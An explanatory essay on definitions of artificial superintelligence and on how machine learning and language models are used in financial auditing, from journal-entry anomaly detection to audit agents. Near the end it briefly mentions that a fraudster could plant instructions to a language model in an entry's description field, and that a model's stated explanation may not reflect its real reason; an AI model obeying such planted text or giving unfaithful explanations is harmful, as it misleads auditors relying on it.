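# The meaning of super AI and its distance from current machine learning

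## What "super AI" means

"Super AI" means artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people across nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built such a system. Philosophers and computer scientists usually write "superintelligence" or "ASI". "Super AI" is more common in business and accounting research, where it is the highest of several levels of AI and the software that companies already use is the lowest.

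Much of that software uses machine learning. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules, such as requiring a second signature on invoices above a certain sum. In machine learning, the programmer writes a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters, until the program's output fits a body of data. In an email spam filter, for example, the procedure adjusts the weight of each word until the filter can separate the messages that people marked as junk from the rest.

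Developers build a large language model by the same method on a far larger scale. They adjust its parameters, often many billions of them, until it predicts the next word in a passage of text well, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom George Musser (2026) interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, points out that although next-word prediction seems a narrow task, a program cannot do it well without learning a lot about the world as well as grammar. An AI agent is a language model that is connected to software tools, such as a browser or a spreadsheet, and can take one action after another towards a goal. The most capable general-purpose models at any given date are called frontier models.

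A financial audit is an independent examination of whether a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud big enough to sway someone who relies on the accounts. A large company can post millions of journal entries (records of transactions in its books) a year, so auditors have traditionally tested samples. Machine learning is used for anomaly detection, in which a program scores every entry by how unusual it is and an auditor looks into the oddest ones.

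A program that scores journal entries, a frontier model that proves theorems and a superintelligence are all called "AI" but have little else in common. We can learn little about one from evidence about another until someone shows the connection.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's book

The British mathematician Irving John Good described the idea decades before the name caught on. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine would be better at it than people and could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people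 need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at all intellectual activities, including designing machines. A machine that beat everyone at law, medicine and chess but could not do engineering would not start an intelligence explosion. One that surpassed people only at designing machines might start it, even though it would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense. Good also guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The field has moved in that direction, since today's language models are artificial neural networks.

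*Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, from History of Information, credits Good with the idea later called the singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, made the name popular. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and our existing models of the future stop working. He traced the word to John von Neumann, who seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Only one of the four routes Vinge saw to that point was a superhumanly intelligent computer of the kind Good described. In the others, large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely coupled to their computers that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

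Vinge also distinguished two meanings of "smarter than human". He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind equal to a person's but much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years of its own time, and doubted that this would produce any human insight.

The definition most people now cite comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. He left open whether it would be conscious and whether it would be a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do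 things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

Sixteen years later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) offered a looser definition, which he called tentative: a mind whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of people in "virtually all" the fields that matter to us. "Greatly" sets a margin, and "virtually all" sets a breadth. The word "virtually" makes sense because some tasks have a ceiling. Correct play at noughts and crosses always earns at least a draw, and no intellect can improve on it. Bostrom's example of a system that fails on breadth is the chess program Deep Fritz, which is smart only within chess. He was willing to speak of superintelligence in a single domain as long as the domain is named. An "engineering superintelligence" would vastly outperform the best human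 minds at engineering and might do nothing else.

The book divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. This is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, the way people are smarter than other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that together they far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields.

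Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence includes groups again, but with a threshold that no present-day company could meet. The line is still hard to draw. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to that chapter, discusses the complaint that organisations are slow. A shop can stop a thief as quickly as a person can protect their own chewing gum, because an employee is there to respond. But the firm planned that response months earlier, when it set up the procedures and incentives. Whether the shop counts as quick or slow depends on whether one times the response or the planning. The same problem arises with AI systems that run as thousands of copies.

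### How business research made it a ladder

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI about as capable as a typical person on most intellectual tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, traces the term to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud, who described systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever work would otherwise need human intelligence. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel took up the term in the early 2000s. Once the human level had a name, writers could describe a progression from narrow AI, which does one kind of task, to general AI and then super AI.

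The sequence was already in popular use when TechTalks' *What is narrow, general and super artificial intelligence* (2017) explained it to general readers. *Siri, Siri, in my hand* (Kaplan and Haenlein, 2019) brought it into management research. The *Business Horizons* article describes artificial narrow, general and super intelligence as "evolutionary stages". It also classifies AI as analytical, human-inspired or humanized, and applies its ideas to cases from universities, corporations and governments. A year later, Kaplan and Haenlein's follow-up, *Rulers of the world, unite!*, listed artificial superintelligence among six debates in which they wanted to separate fact from utopia.

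The meaning of super AI changed in two ways when the term moved from philosophy to management. Kaplan and Haenlein describe systems at the highest stage as self-aware and conscious, while repeating almost word for word the scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills of Bostrom's 1998 definition. Bostrom had deliberately left consciousness out of that definition. An accountant who learns the term from the business literature may therefore conclude that super AI must have feelings, and that evidence about what a system can do hardly bears on whether it qualifies. The second change is the word "stages", which suggests that each level leads to the next. Neither Good's nor Bostrom's definition implies that a better fraud detector is a step towards a superintelligence.

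Textbooks and company websites now present the division of AI into narrow, general and super as settled. eCampusOntario's *Types of AI*, a chapter from an information-systems textbook, sorts all AI into these three types "based on ability". IBM uses the same types on its website, and counts even ChatGPT as narrow because it only does text-based chat. That is a strange use of "narrow", since people can use chat to ask the model about nearly anything.

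The levels are hard to define, especially the middle one, AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the companies' definitions. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google's definition requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's requires it to match people at all tasks. Leaked documents show that a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI at one time tied the term to 100 billion dollars in profits. Definitions also vary in the research literature. The common definitions listed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) include a system that does most professions as well as a typical human and a system that matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The second is far more demanding and is close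 to what other people call superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" nowadays mean ASI.

The ladder also combines two different quantities, since the step from narrow to general is a gain in breadth and the step from general to super is a gain in performance. A pocket calculator, to use Musser's example, is superhuman but extremely narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The ladder puts the calculator at the bottom and has no good place for the early language models.

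### Performance against breadth

*Position: Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), separates performance from generality in a grid. The rows give performance, meaning how a system compares with people at a task. The columns give generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. The paper places systems from 2023 in the cells.

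| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator, compiler | people working through software, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none in 2023 |
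| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none in 2023 |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none in 2023 |
| 5. Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | artificial superintelligence; none in 2023 |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. For written English, that means adults who read and write English fluently. In the general column, a system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so it may be far better at some. In September 2023, for instance, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics, and so rated them Level 1 overall. Those ratings are three years old, a very long time in this field.

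In their grid, Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so a system need not be conscious to count as superintelligent. Physical skills add to a system's generality but are not required. To be general, a system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. It only has to be capable of the work, even if nobody has put it to use. Autonomy has a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because people who deploy a very capable system can still choose to limit its autonomy.

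Morris and colleagues define a superintelligence on their grid as a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. A system only slightly better than the best person at each task would meet that definition, whereas Good wrote "far surpass" and Bostrom "greatly exceeds". Morris and colleagues expect a real superintelligence to also do things that people cannot do at all, possibly including communicating with animals, but their definition does not require it.

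Morris and colleagues defined breadth less fully than performance. They did not settle which tasks make up the "wide range" or what share of them a system must pass. They thought the share would be very high but probably below 100%, since no individual person is good at everything either. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. Their alternative, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, has five levels of generality. A Level 4 system can handle most domains of human cognitive work, and a Level 5 system can handle all of them. This seems an improvement, because the interesting cases in 2026 are systems that can do more than one task but not every task.

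### A chess engine, AlphaFold and a journal-entry detector

Chess engines show how performance can improve without any change in breadth. Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at Level 4 of the narrow column. They place Stockfish, a free program that now beats every human player, at Level 5 of the same column.

AlphaFold, built by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It does this better than the world's top scientists, so it too belongs at Level 5. The grid does not take value into account, so AlphaFold shares a cell with the chess engine Stockfish, even though it is far more valuable to biology.

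Morris and colleagues did not rate any audit software, but their rules can be applied to a program that detects suspicious journal entries. A version that only applies tests someone wrote by hand, such as flagging every round sum posted on a Sunday, belongs with the simple rule-based systems at Level 1. The level of a version that learned from data depends on how the task is described. If the task is to rank two million entries within an hour by how far each departs from the rest, the detector is at Level 5, because no human can do that. If the task is to find the entries that misstate the accounts, the detector may not get past Level 1 or 2. A strange entry may record the genuine sale of a building, and a fraudster may have made a false entry look ordinary, so a skilled auditor who can read the contract and question the staff will probably judge better than the detector's score alone.

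The more flattering description is somewhat suspect, because calculators are at Level 0, outside AI altogether, even though no person can match their arithmetic. Speed at a mechanical step is easy to achieve, but an auditor ultimately needs judgment.

The detector stays in the narrow column with the other two, whichever level one picks. AlphaFold is superhuman at its own task but cannot do unrelated ones, such as reading an invoice. A detector that caught every fraud in every ledger would be superb narrow AI. Bostrom's rule might allow calling it a "fraud-detection superintelligence", because the name states the restriction. To count as a superintelligence without that restriction, the detector would have to do almost everything else as well.

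### Measuring intelligence over every task

The grid leaves "almost everything else" vague. Sixteen years earlier, in *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) had tried to remove this vagueness completely by counting every task that a computer could set. Marcus Hutter had already developed a mathematical theory of an ideal learner, and Legg later helped found DeepMind.

"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" starts by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts. An environment is whatever it acts on, and it sends back observations along with a number called the reward, which measures how well the agent is doing. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess wins the coins. The best policy with fair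 coins is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, a capable agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Nearly any game, exam or job can be described in these terms.

The score of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and Υ(π), upsilon of pi, is its universal intelligence. The letter μ stands for one environment, and *E* for the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could work out and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. The sign Σ means adding up the results over every environment in the set.

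The remaining term is the weight, 2 to the power of minus *K*(μ). *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth. The environments cannot all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Under this weighting, agents that favor simple explanations do well on average.

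Deep Blue scores close to zero on this measure. It collects a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has very little weight because chess is complicated to describe, and Deep Blue is useless in every other environment. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it. A crude program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in any environment. AlphaFold and the journal-entry detector would score as badly as Deep Blue.

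The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which considers every environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and the evidence so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. This gives superintelligence an exact upper limit. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the definition into a practical test that estimates the score from a sample of environments.

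Economists and statisticians have raised a different objection. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. This matters because the weights determine how much each environment counts, and different weights could reverse the ranking of two agents. Whether any single scale can capture intelligence is a larger dispute. The measure also doesn't specify a human level. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score and wondered whether people would do so well, given how much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The formula therefore defines "more intelligent" and an upper limit, but not the point where superintelligence begins.

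### DeepMind's bar

Google DeepMind researchers returned to that gap in June 2026 with *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose fourteen authors include Legg and Hutter. The paper uses the 2007 measure as background, placing AGI and ASI as regions on a continuum of intelligence that ends at AIXI. It defines AGI as roughly matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues. An ASI must have superhuman abilities across virtually all domains of human interest, and the paper names AlphaFold and AlphaGo as systems that don't qualify.

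Genewein and colleagues then add a concrete comparison, which earlier definitions lack. They describe a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. They compare the group's size to that of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. Under their definition, a superintelligence reliably outperforms such groups on virtually any problem and needs perhaps a tenth of the time. If the group has 20,000 members, that is 200,000 years of expert labour against one year of the machine's.

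Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with groups of people because of how AI systems run. A company can operate one model as millions of simultaneous copies, which can share what they learn far faster than people can talk. If the standard were a single human, someone would first have to decide whether those copies count as one mind or many. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the bar so high that the answer doesn't matter. The ASI can be a collective, but it has to outperform the best group that people could assemble from the whole population, and also any individual who would do better than that group at a given problem.

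Fixing the date at 2010 keeps the standard from changing as better tools extend human ability. If the experts could use whatever tools existed at the time, a system might qualify in January and fail in December because the experts had gained better software. In the extreme case, they could spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then give it the problem, so no machine could ever count as ahead of humanity. Genewein and colleagues judge that even the large group of experts in their definition could not have done this with 2010 technology.

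They considered and dropped another definition, which would call a system superintelligent once a large group of people can add nothing to its performance. People who use AI to amplify their own abilities might keep adding something for a long time, which could make this standard much harder to meet. The wording could also mislead readers into thinking people would have no role left, when people would still have to decide which results are useful to them.

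Nobody can stage the contest, because there is no way to seal 20,000 experts in 2010. The closest evidence is an AI result on a problem that a whole field had worked on for many years without success, and such results now exist. An updated version of *From AGI to ASI* reports that models built by OpenAI and Anthropic have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. These suggest that AI can meet DeepMind's standard on some individual problems. But the definition requires this on virtually all problems, and a proof in theoretical computer science is not evidence that AI can run a hospital or audit a bank.

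### One system, two verdicts

The definitions classify AlphaFold the same way but differ on systems that are both broad and very good, which are the ones people will argue about.

A program that narrowly beat the best living person at almost every intellectual task would be a superintelligence by the definition of Morris and colleagues, but not by Bostrom's, which requires a larger lead. It would meet Bostrom's definition if it were far better than the best human experts in nearly every field, including the best surgeon at diagnosis and the best lawyer at drafting. Even then, it might well lose to 20,000 coordinated specialists given ten years to develop a new vaccine, and to similar groups on other problems of that size. If so, it would fall short of the DeepMind bar set by Genewein and colleagues. They write that a system at the level of human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably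 also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and ASI as they use the terms.

The definitions differ even more clearly on speed. Bostrom would class a mind no better than a capable person's, but a thousand times faster, as a speed superintelligence. In the one year that DeepMind's bar allows, it would do a thousand years of thinking, while its opponents would do 200,000. A thousand unbroken years of thought in one mind may be worth more than the same time divided among many people who have to coordinate, but that advantage would have to be very large to make up for a gap of two hundred to one.

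The program's owner could also make up the difference by running more copies. Two hundred of them would match the experts hour for hour, and if they cooperated well enough, the collection might meet DeepMind's definition. The same program could therefore fail that definition on one computer and meet it in a large data centre, although a single copy would already be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

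## How machine learning is used in auditing

Audit software is far below any of these thresholds for super AI. Each program does one job on one kind of data, and the oldest types of program have been routine for years. When the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, reviewed the subject in 2020, it found that data analysis software was pervasive in journal entry testing. Audit firms have since added contract-reading programs and, most recently, AI agents.

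### How a program scores a journal entry

A journal entry records a transaction as matching debits and credits. When a company buys a £900 laptop on credit, the entry adds £900 to its equipment and £900 to what it owes suppliers. Accounting software stores the entry as a header and a set of lines. The header contains the document's number, type, date, time and currency. Each line contains an account, an amount and a code for debit or credit.

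International auditing standards require auditors to test journal entries directly. Auditors usually use red-flag rules, which experienced accountants write based on past frauds. A rule might flag entries posted late at night, or a supplier whose bank details keep changing. Fraudsters can learn the rules and work around them, and the rules can miss schemes that the accountants didn't anticipate.

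*Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that learned from the ledger what ordinary bookkeeping looks like, instead of relying on a list of signs of fraud. The researchers, some of whom worked at the audit firm PwC, used a full year of entries from each of two SAP accounting systems. Their network was an autoencoder, which compresses each record through a narrow middle layer and is trained to reproduce the original.

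The network takes numbers as input, so the researchers first turned each entry into a row of zeros and ones. If a ledger uses 50 account codes, the row has 50 positions for the account, with a one for the code the entry uses and zeros in the other 49. The six attributes they kept from the first ledger filled 401 positions. Their best network reduced those 401 numbers, layer by layer, to three, and then expanded the three back to 401. Training adjusted its parameters to make the output match the input as closely as possible across the whole ledger. Three numbers cannot hold every detail of every entry, so the network matches the input best by capturing the most common patterns, such as which account usually goes with which type of document.

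The error in the copy then serves as a measure of strangeness:

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(x_j - \hat{x}_j\right)^2$$

Here *x* with the subscript *j* is one number in the entry, the same letter with a hat is the network's copy of it, and *k* is how many numbers the entry contains. The network copies a rent payment posted to the usual account almost exactly, so *E* is close to zero. If someone posts rent to an account that normally holds travel costs, the network tends to return the usual account instead, which makes *E* high.

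This error is good at catching what Schreyer and colleagues call local anomalies, in which each value is common but the combination is rare. They also wanted to catch global anomalies, in which a single value is rare in itself, such as a currency the company hardly ever uses. Auditors told them that global anomalies usually turn out to be mistakes. Local ones carry more risk of fraud, because a fraudster tries to make a false entry look ordinary. The final score therefore has two parts:

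$$\text{score} = \alpha \, RE + (1-\alpha)\, AP$$

*RE* is the copying error rescaled from 0 to 1, *AP* depends on how often each of the entry's values occurs in the ledger, and α sets the balance between them. As printed in the paper, *AP* rises when the values are common, so anyone using the formula has to reverse that term to pick out rare values.

Nobody knew which entries in the two ledgers were fraudulent, if any were, so the researchers planted artificial anomalies. The first ledger had 307,457 lines, 95 of them planted. The best network flagged 482 lines, including all 95, so about one in five flagged lines was a planted anomaly. The simplest network had to flag 19,233 lines to catch the same 95. In the second ledger, the best network flagged 1,080 of 172,990 lines to catch 100 planted ones.

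The researchers kept only models that caught every planted entry, so the perfect catch rate is less impressive than it looks. More than half of the planted entries in the first ledger also contained values that appeared nowhere else in it, which made them very easy to spot. The number of false alarms is a more useful result, and the autoencoder raised fewer than the four older statistical methods it was compared with.

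The researchers reviewed the other flags and found some that an auditor would want to know about: postings to the wrong account, entries with no currency, goods for a regular customer booked to a different company code, and rent payments slightly off the normal amount. The paper reports no confirmed fraud among them.

The isolation forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou published in 2008, does the same job without a neural network. It takes a random sample of entries, picks a column at random and splits the sample at a random value, for instance into amounts above and below £4,000. It keeps splitting the parts in the same way until each entry is alone. Unusual entries end up alone early. If one payment is £2 million and all the others are under £10,000, almost any random cut in the amount column separates the big one at once. The program repeats this on many samples and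 averages the results:

$$s(x) = 2^{-h(x)/c}$$

In this formula, *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate the entry, and *c* is the number expected for a sample of that size, about 10 for 256 entries. An entry that takes 10 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes 3 scores about 0.8.

With either method, the auditor gets a list of entries sorted by score and decides how far down to read. For each entry, the auditor finds the invoice or contract behind it, checks who posted and approved it, asks the client's staff to explain it and records the conclusion. It is worth starting at the top, since 66 of the 95 highest-scoring lines in the first ledger of Schreyer and colleagues were planted anomalies, a much higher rate than one in five.

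### Why most flags are false alarms

Real fraud is much rarer than the planted kind, and this limits what any detector can do. Suppose that a ledger has 1,000,000 entries and 100 of them are fraudulent. A detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags only 1% of the honest entries. It raises 90 true alarms. But 1% of the 999,900 honest entries is 9,999, so the auditor gets 10,089 flags in total:

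$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Fewer than one in a hundred flags is a fraud, even though the detector sounds excellent. Checking every flag at fifteen minutes each would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's work, and would still miss ten frauds.

Catching more of the frauds hardly changes the share of flagged entries that are fraudulent. If a detector found all 100 frauds but still flagged 1% of honest entries, only about 1% of the entries it flagged would be fraudulent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share to about 8%. This is why researchers care so much about false alarms, and why a vendor's claim to catch 90% of frauds means little without the false alarm rate and the share of test entries that were fraudulent.

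The detector is still useful. An entry picked at random from this ledger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fraudulent, while a flagged entry has a chance of about 1 in 112. An auditor is therefore far more likely to find fraud by checking a few hundred flagged entries than by checking the same number at random.

### Language models on the ledger

A language model can read the text in an entry, such as "refund per J. Smith, see email", as well as the codes and amounts. In *AuditCopilot*, Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps, without training the model. Their program put each entry into a prompt with facts about the whole ledger, such as where the amount ranks among all amounts and how often the same person posts. The prompt also included whether an isolation forest had flagged the entry. The model answered whether the entry was anomalous and gave a short explanation.

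One test used 5,000 synthetic entries made to resemble a medium-sized company's books. Fifty of the entries were anomalous. "Rule-based tests" in the table are the red-flag rules that auditors already use.

| Method | Anomalies caught, of 50 | False alarms | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tests | 50 | 942 | 5% |
| Isolation forest | 50 | 169 | 23% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 80% |
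| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 78 | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 10% |
| Gemma 2B | 49 | 685 | 7% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 49 | 711 | 6% |

The last column comes from the raw counts. The paper reports higher figures, such as 90% for Mistral 8B, apparently because it averages the result for flagged entries with the result for unflagged ones.

Mistral 8B did far better than the rules, but three of the six language models raised more false alarms than the isolation forest, even though their prompts included its results. Size didn't predict success, since Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model did much worse than its 8-billion-parameter one. An audit firm could not have guessed from the models' descriptions which to trust.

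The anomaly rate in this test was also 1%, a hundred times higher than in the example above. If Mistral 8B kept the same error rates on a ledger of a million entries with 100 frauds, it would catch about 96 of them and raise around 2,400 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of the entries it flagged would be fraudulent.

Kadir and colleagues also tested models on 5,000 transactions from a real company. With the isolation forest's classifications in its prompt, Gemma 7B caught 256 of the 329 suspicious transactions and raised 32 false alarms, while the forest alone caught 315 and raised 719. Without those classifications, Gemma 7B's false alarms rose to 1,973, but that figure is unreliable because the counts for that run add up to 5,300 transactions instead of 5,000. The researchers conclude that the forest's classifications are crucial for avoiding false alarms, but the other two models they tested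 this way both raised fewer false alarms without them.

A bigger problem is that nobody had investigated the real transactions, so the researchers used the rule-based tests to label which ones were suspicious. If a language model spotted a fraud that the rules had missed, the scoring would count it as a false alarm. The test on real data therefore measures how closely a model agrees with the rules it is supposed to improve on.

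Ledgers are confidential, so the researchers mostly chose small models that a firm can run on its own computers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would handle the same entries. But some of the risks the paper lists apply to any language model. A model's explanation may not be the real reason for its verdict, and a fraudster could write instructions to the model in an entry's description field.

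### Predicting fraud from published accounts

All of these tools need access to the company's accounting records. Investors and regulators usually see only the published financial statements, so researchers also try to predict fraud from those statements.

Bao, Ke and colleagues made the best-known attempt to detect accounting fraud with machine learning in *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms* (2020). Their data covered every listed US company from 1991 to 2008, with one record per company per year. They identified fraudulent records using misstatements that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had described in its enforcement releases, according to their summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (2020). They used only financial data, which kept the method cheap and let them apply it to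 any listed company, although they noted that other information, such as an executive's personal behaviour, can also help to predict fraud.

Earlier models mostly used financial ratios, such as debt to assets, and combined them with logistic regression, which gives each ratio a fixed weight. Bao and colleagues instead used the raw numbers from the statements and ensemble learning, which combines many simple models, in this case decision trees. Each tree is a short series of questions, such as whether receivables exceed a certain sum. The program builds the trees one after another and gives extra weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong.

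Fraud is rare here too. *Detecting Accounting Frauds in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, an earlier conference paper from the same project, notes that fraudulent company-years often make up less than 1% of the data. A model that labeled every company honest would be right more than 99% of the time but would detect no fraud. The 2020 method trains each tree on a sample that leaves out most of the honest records so that they don't outweigh the fraudulent ones.

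Bao and colleagues describe their fraud detection model as state of the art, but its results are disputed. Walker, in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, reran the published code on the published data and examined the assumption that drives the results. The dispute is about frauds that last several years. A company that inflates its revenue from 2001 to 2005 appears in the data five times with similar numbers. If some of those years are in the training data and others are in the test data, the model can score well by recognising the company, which would not help it find a new fraud. The reported performance therefore depends on how the researchers label and separate such cases.

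The journal later published an erratum to Bao et al. (2020). Gow (2022) argued in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* that the paper and erratum together are still likely to mislead readers about the main findings, and that some form of retraction seems appropriate. He suggested that the journal could retract the article and republish a corrected version. The paper's reported accuracy is therefore not safe to rely on.

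Even with perfect data handling, some fraudulent companies would be labelled honest, because the SEC does not find every fraud. The model learns to recognise the kinds of fraud that regulators detected and pursued before 2009, which may not be the kinds that matter most now.

### Reading contracts and board minutes

Much of what auditors need to know is in documents. For example, a contract may let the customer return the goods, which affects when the company can count the sale as revenue. Reading every contract takes too long, so auditors test a sample.

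The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes how a hypothetical firm might use a language model to choose which contracts to test. The program first splits each contract into numbered passages so that the model can cite the exact source of each finding. Using a prompt written in advance by specialists, the model then extracts passages that may indicate risk. Some of these are straightforward, such as a refund clause or a term longer than a set limit, while others need interpretation, such as wording that affects whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually or all at once. The program gives the passages that need interpretation back to the model, with a separate prompt for each kind of risk. An ordinary calculation then adds up the results into a score for each contract, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

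Splitting the work this way means the model does one thing at a time, which reduces the chance that it skips something. An auditor can also follow the citations to see why a contract scored high. The model is instructed to refer a passage to a person when its meaning is unclear.

A contract with a low score gets much less attention. In the FRC's example, the auditor considers only whether the model's overall output fits what the team knows about the company, and nobody checks how it classified each contract. If the model overlooks an unusual clause, the auditor may never see that contract. The firm therefore has to test the tool thoroughly before use, on contracts from different industries and with different wording.

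The guidance is stricter about board minutes. In its hypothetical example, a tool summarises the minutes of each meeting, looks for themes across the year and combines the two into a single summary. The auditor still has to read the minutes, because the FRC is unsure whether current models' summaries would be consistently good enough to rely on alone. Such a tool can point the auditor to the right pages and catch things that a tired reader would miss, but it saves less time than a firm might hope.

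Auditors can also make errors when a tool's output is correct. If a tool summarises the lease clauses in a set of contracts, a hurried auditor may mistake the result for a summary of the full contracts and miss an obligation unrelated to leases. Deloitte's audit teams already use AI to summarise board minutes and extract information from complex contracts, according to a news story on CAalley, a site for Indian accountants.

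### Assistants and agents at the large firms

Audit firms first used language models for office work. Staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, asked mostly larger firms how they used generative AI. According to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI*, some firms let staff use it for administrative documents and first drafts of memos and presentations. CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* also lists summarizing accounting policies and searching the firm's own guidance. It describes use in substantive testing, the direct checking of amounts in the accounts, as just beginning.

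Agents go further by carrying out a series of steps. On 7 April 2026, EY (2026) announced a worldwide rollout of AI agents for use in 160,000 audits. The agents work inside the firm's existing audit platform, which 130,000 staff use every day and which processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *EY Rolls Out Agentic AI in Assurance Across Its Global Network*. They are meant to help teams coordinate complex tasks, respond to changing risks and consult up-to-date accounting guidance. EY expects the technology to support every activity in an audit by 2028, according to The Paypers' *EY launches agentic AI in audit across global and MENA markets*.

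These figures, which come from EY, describe the size of the rollout but not how much of a typical audit the agents do or how well they do it. They do show why firms want the help. If the platform's data were spread evenly across audits, each would involve nearly nine million lines, and a detector that flagged 1% of them would give the team almost 90,000 to check.

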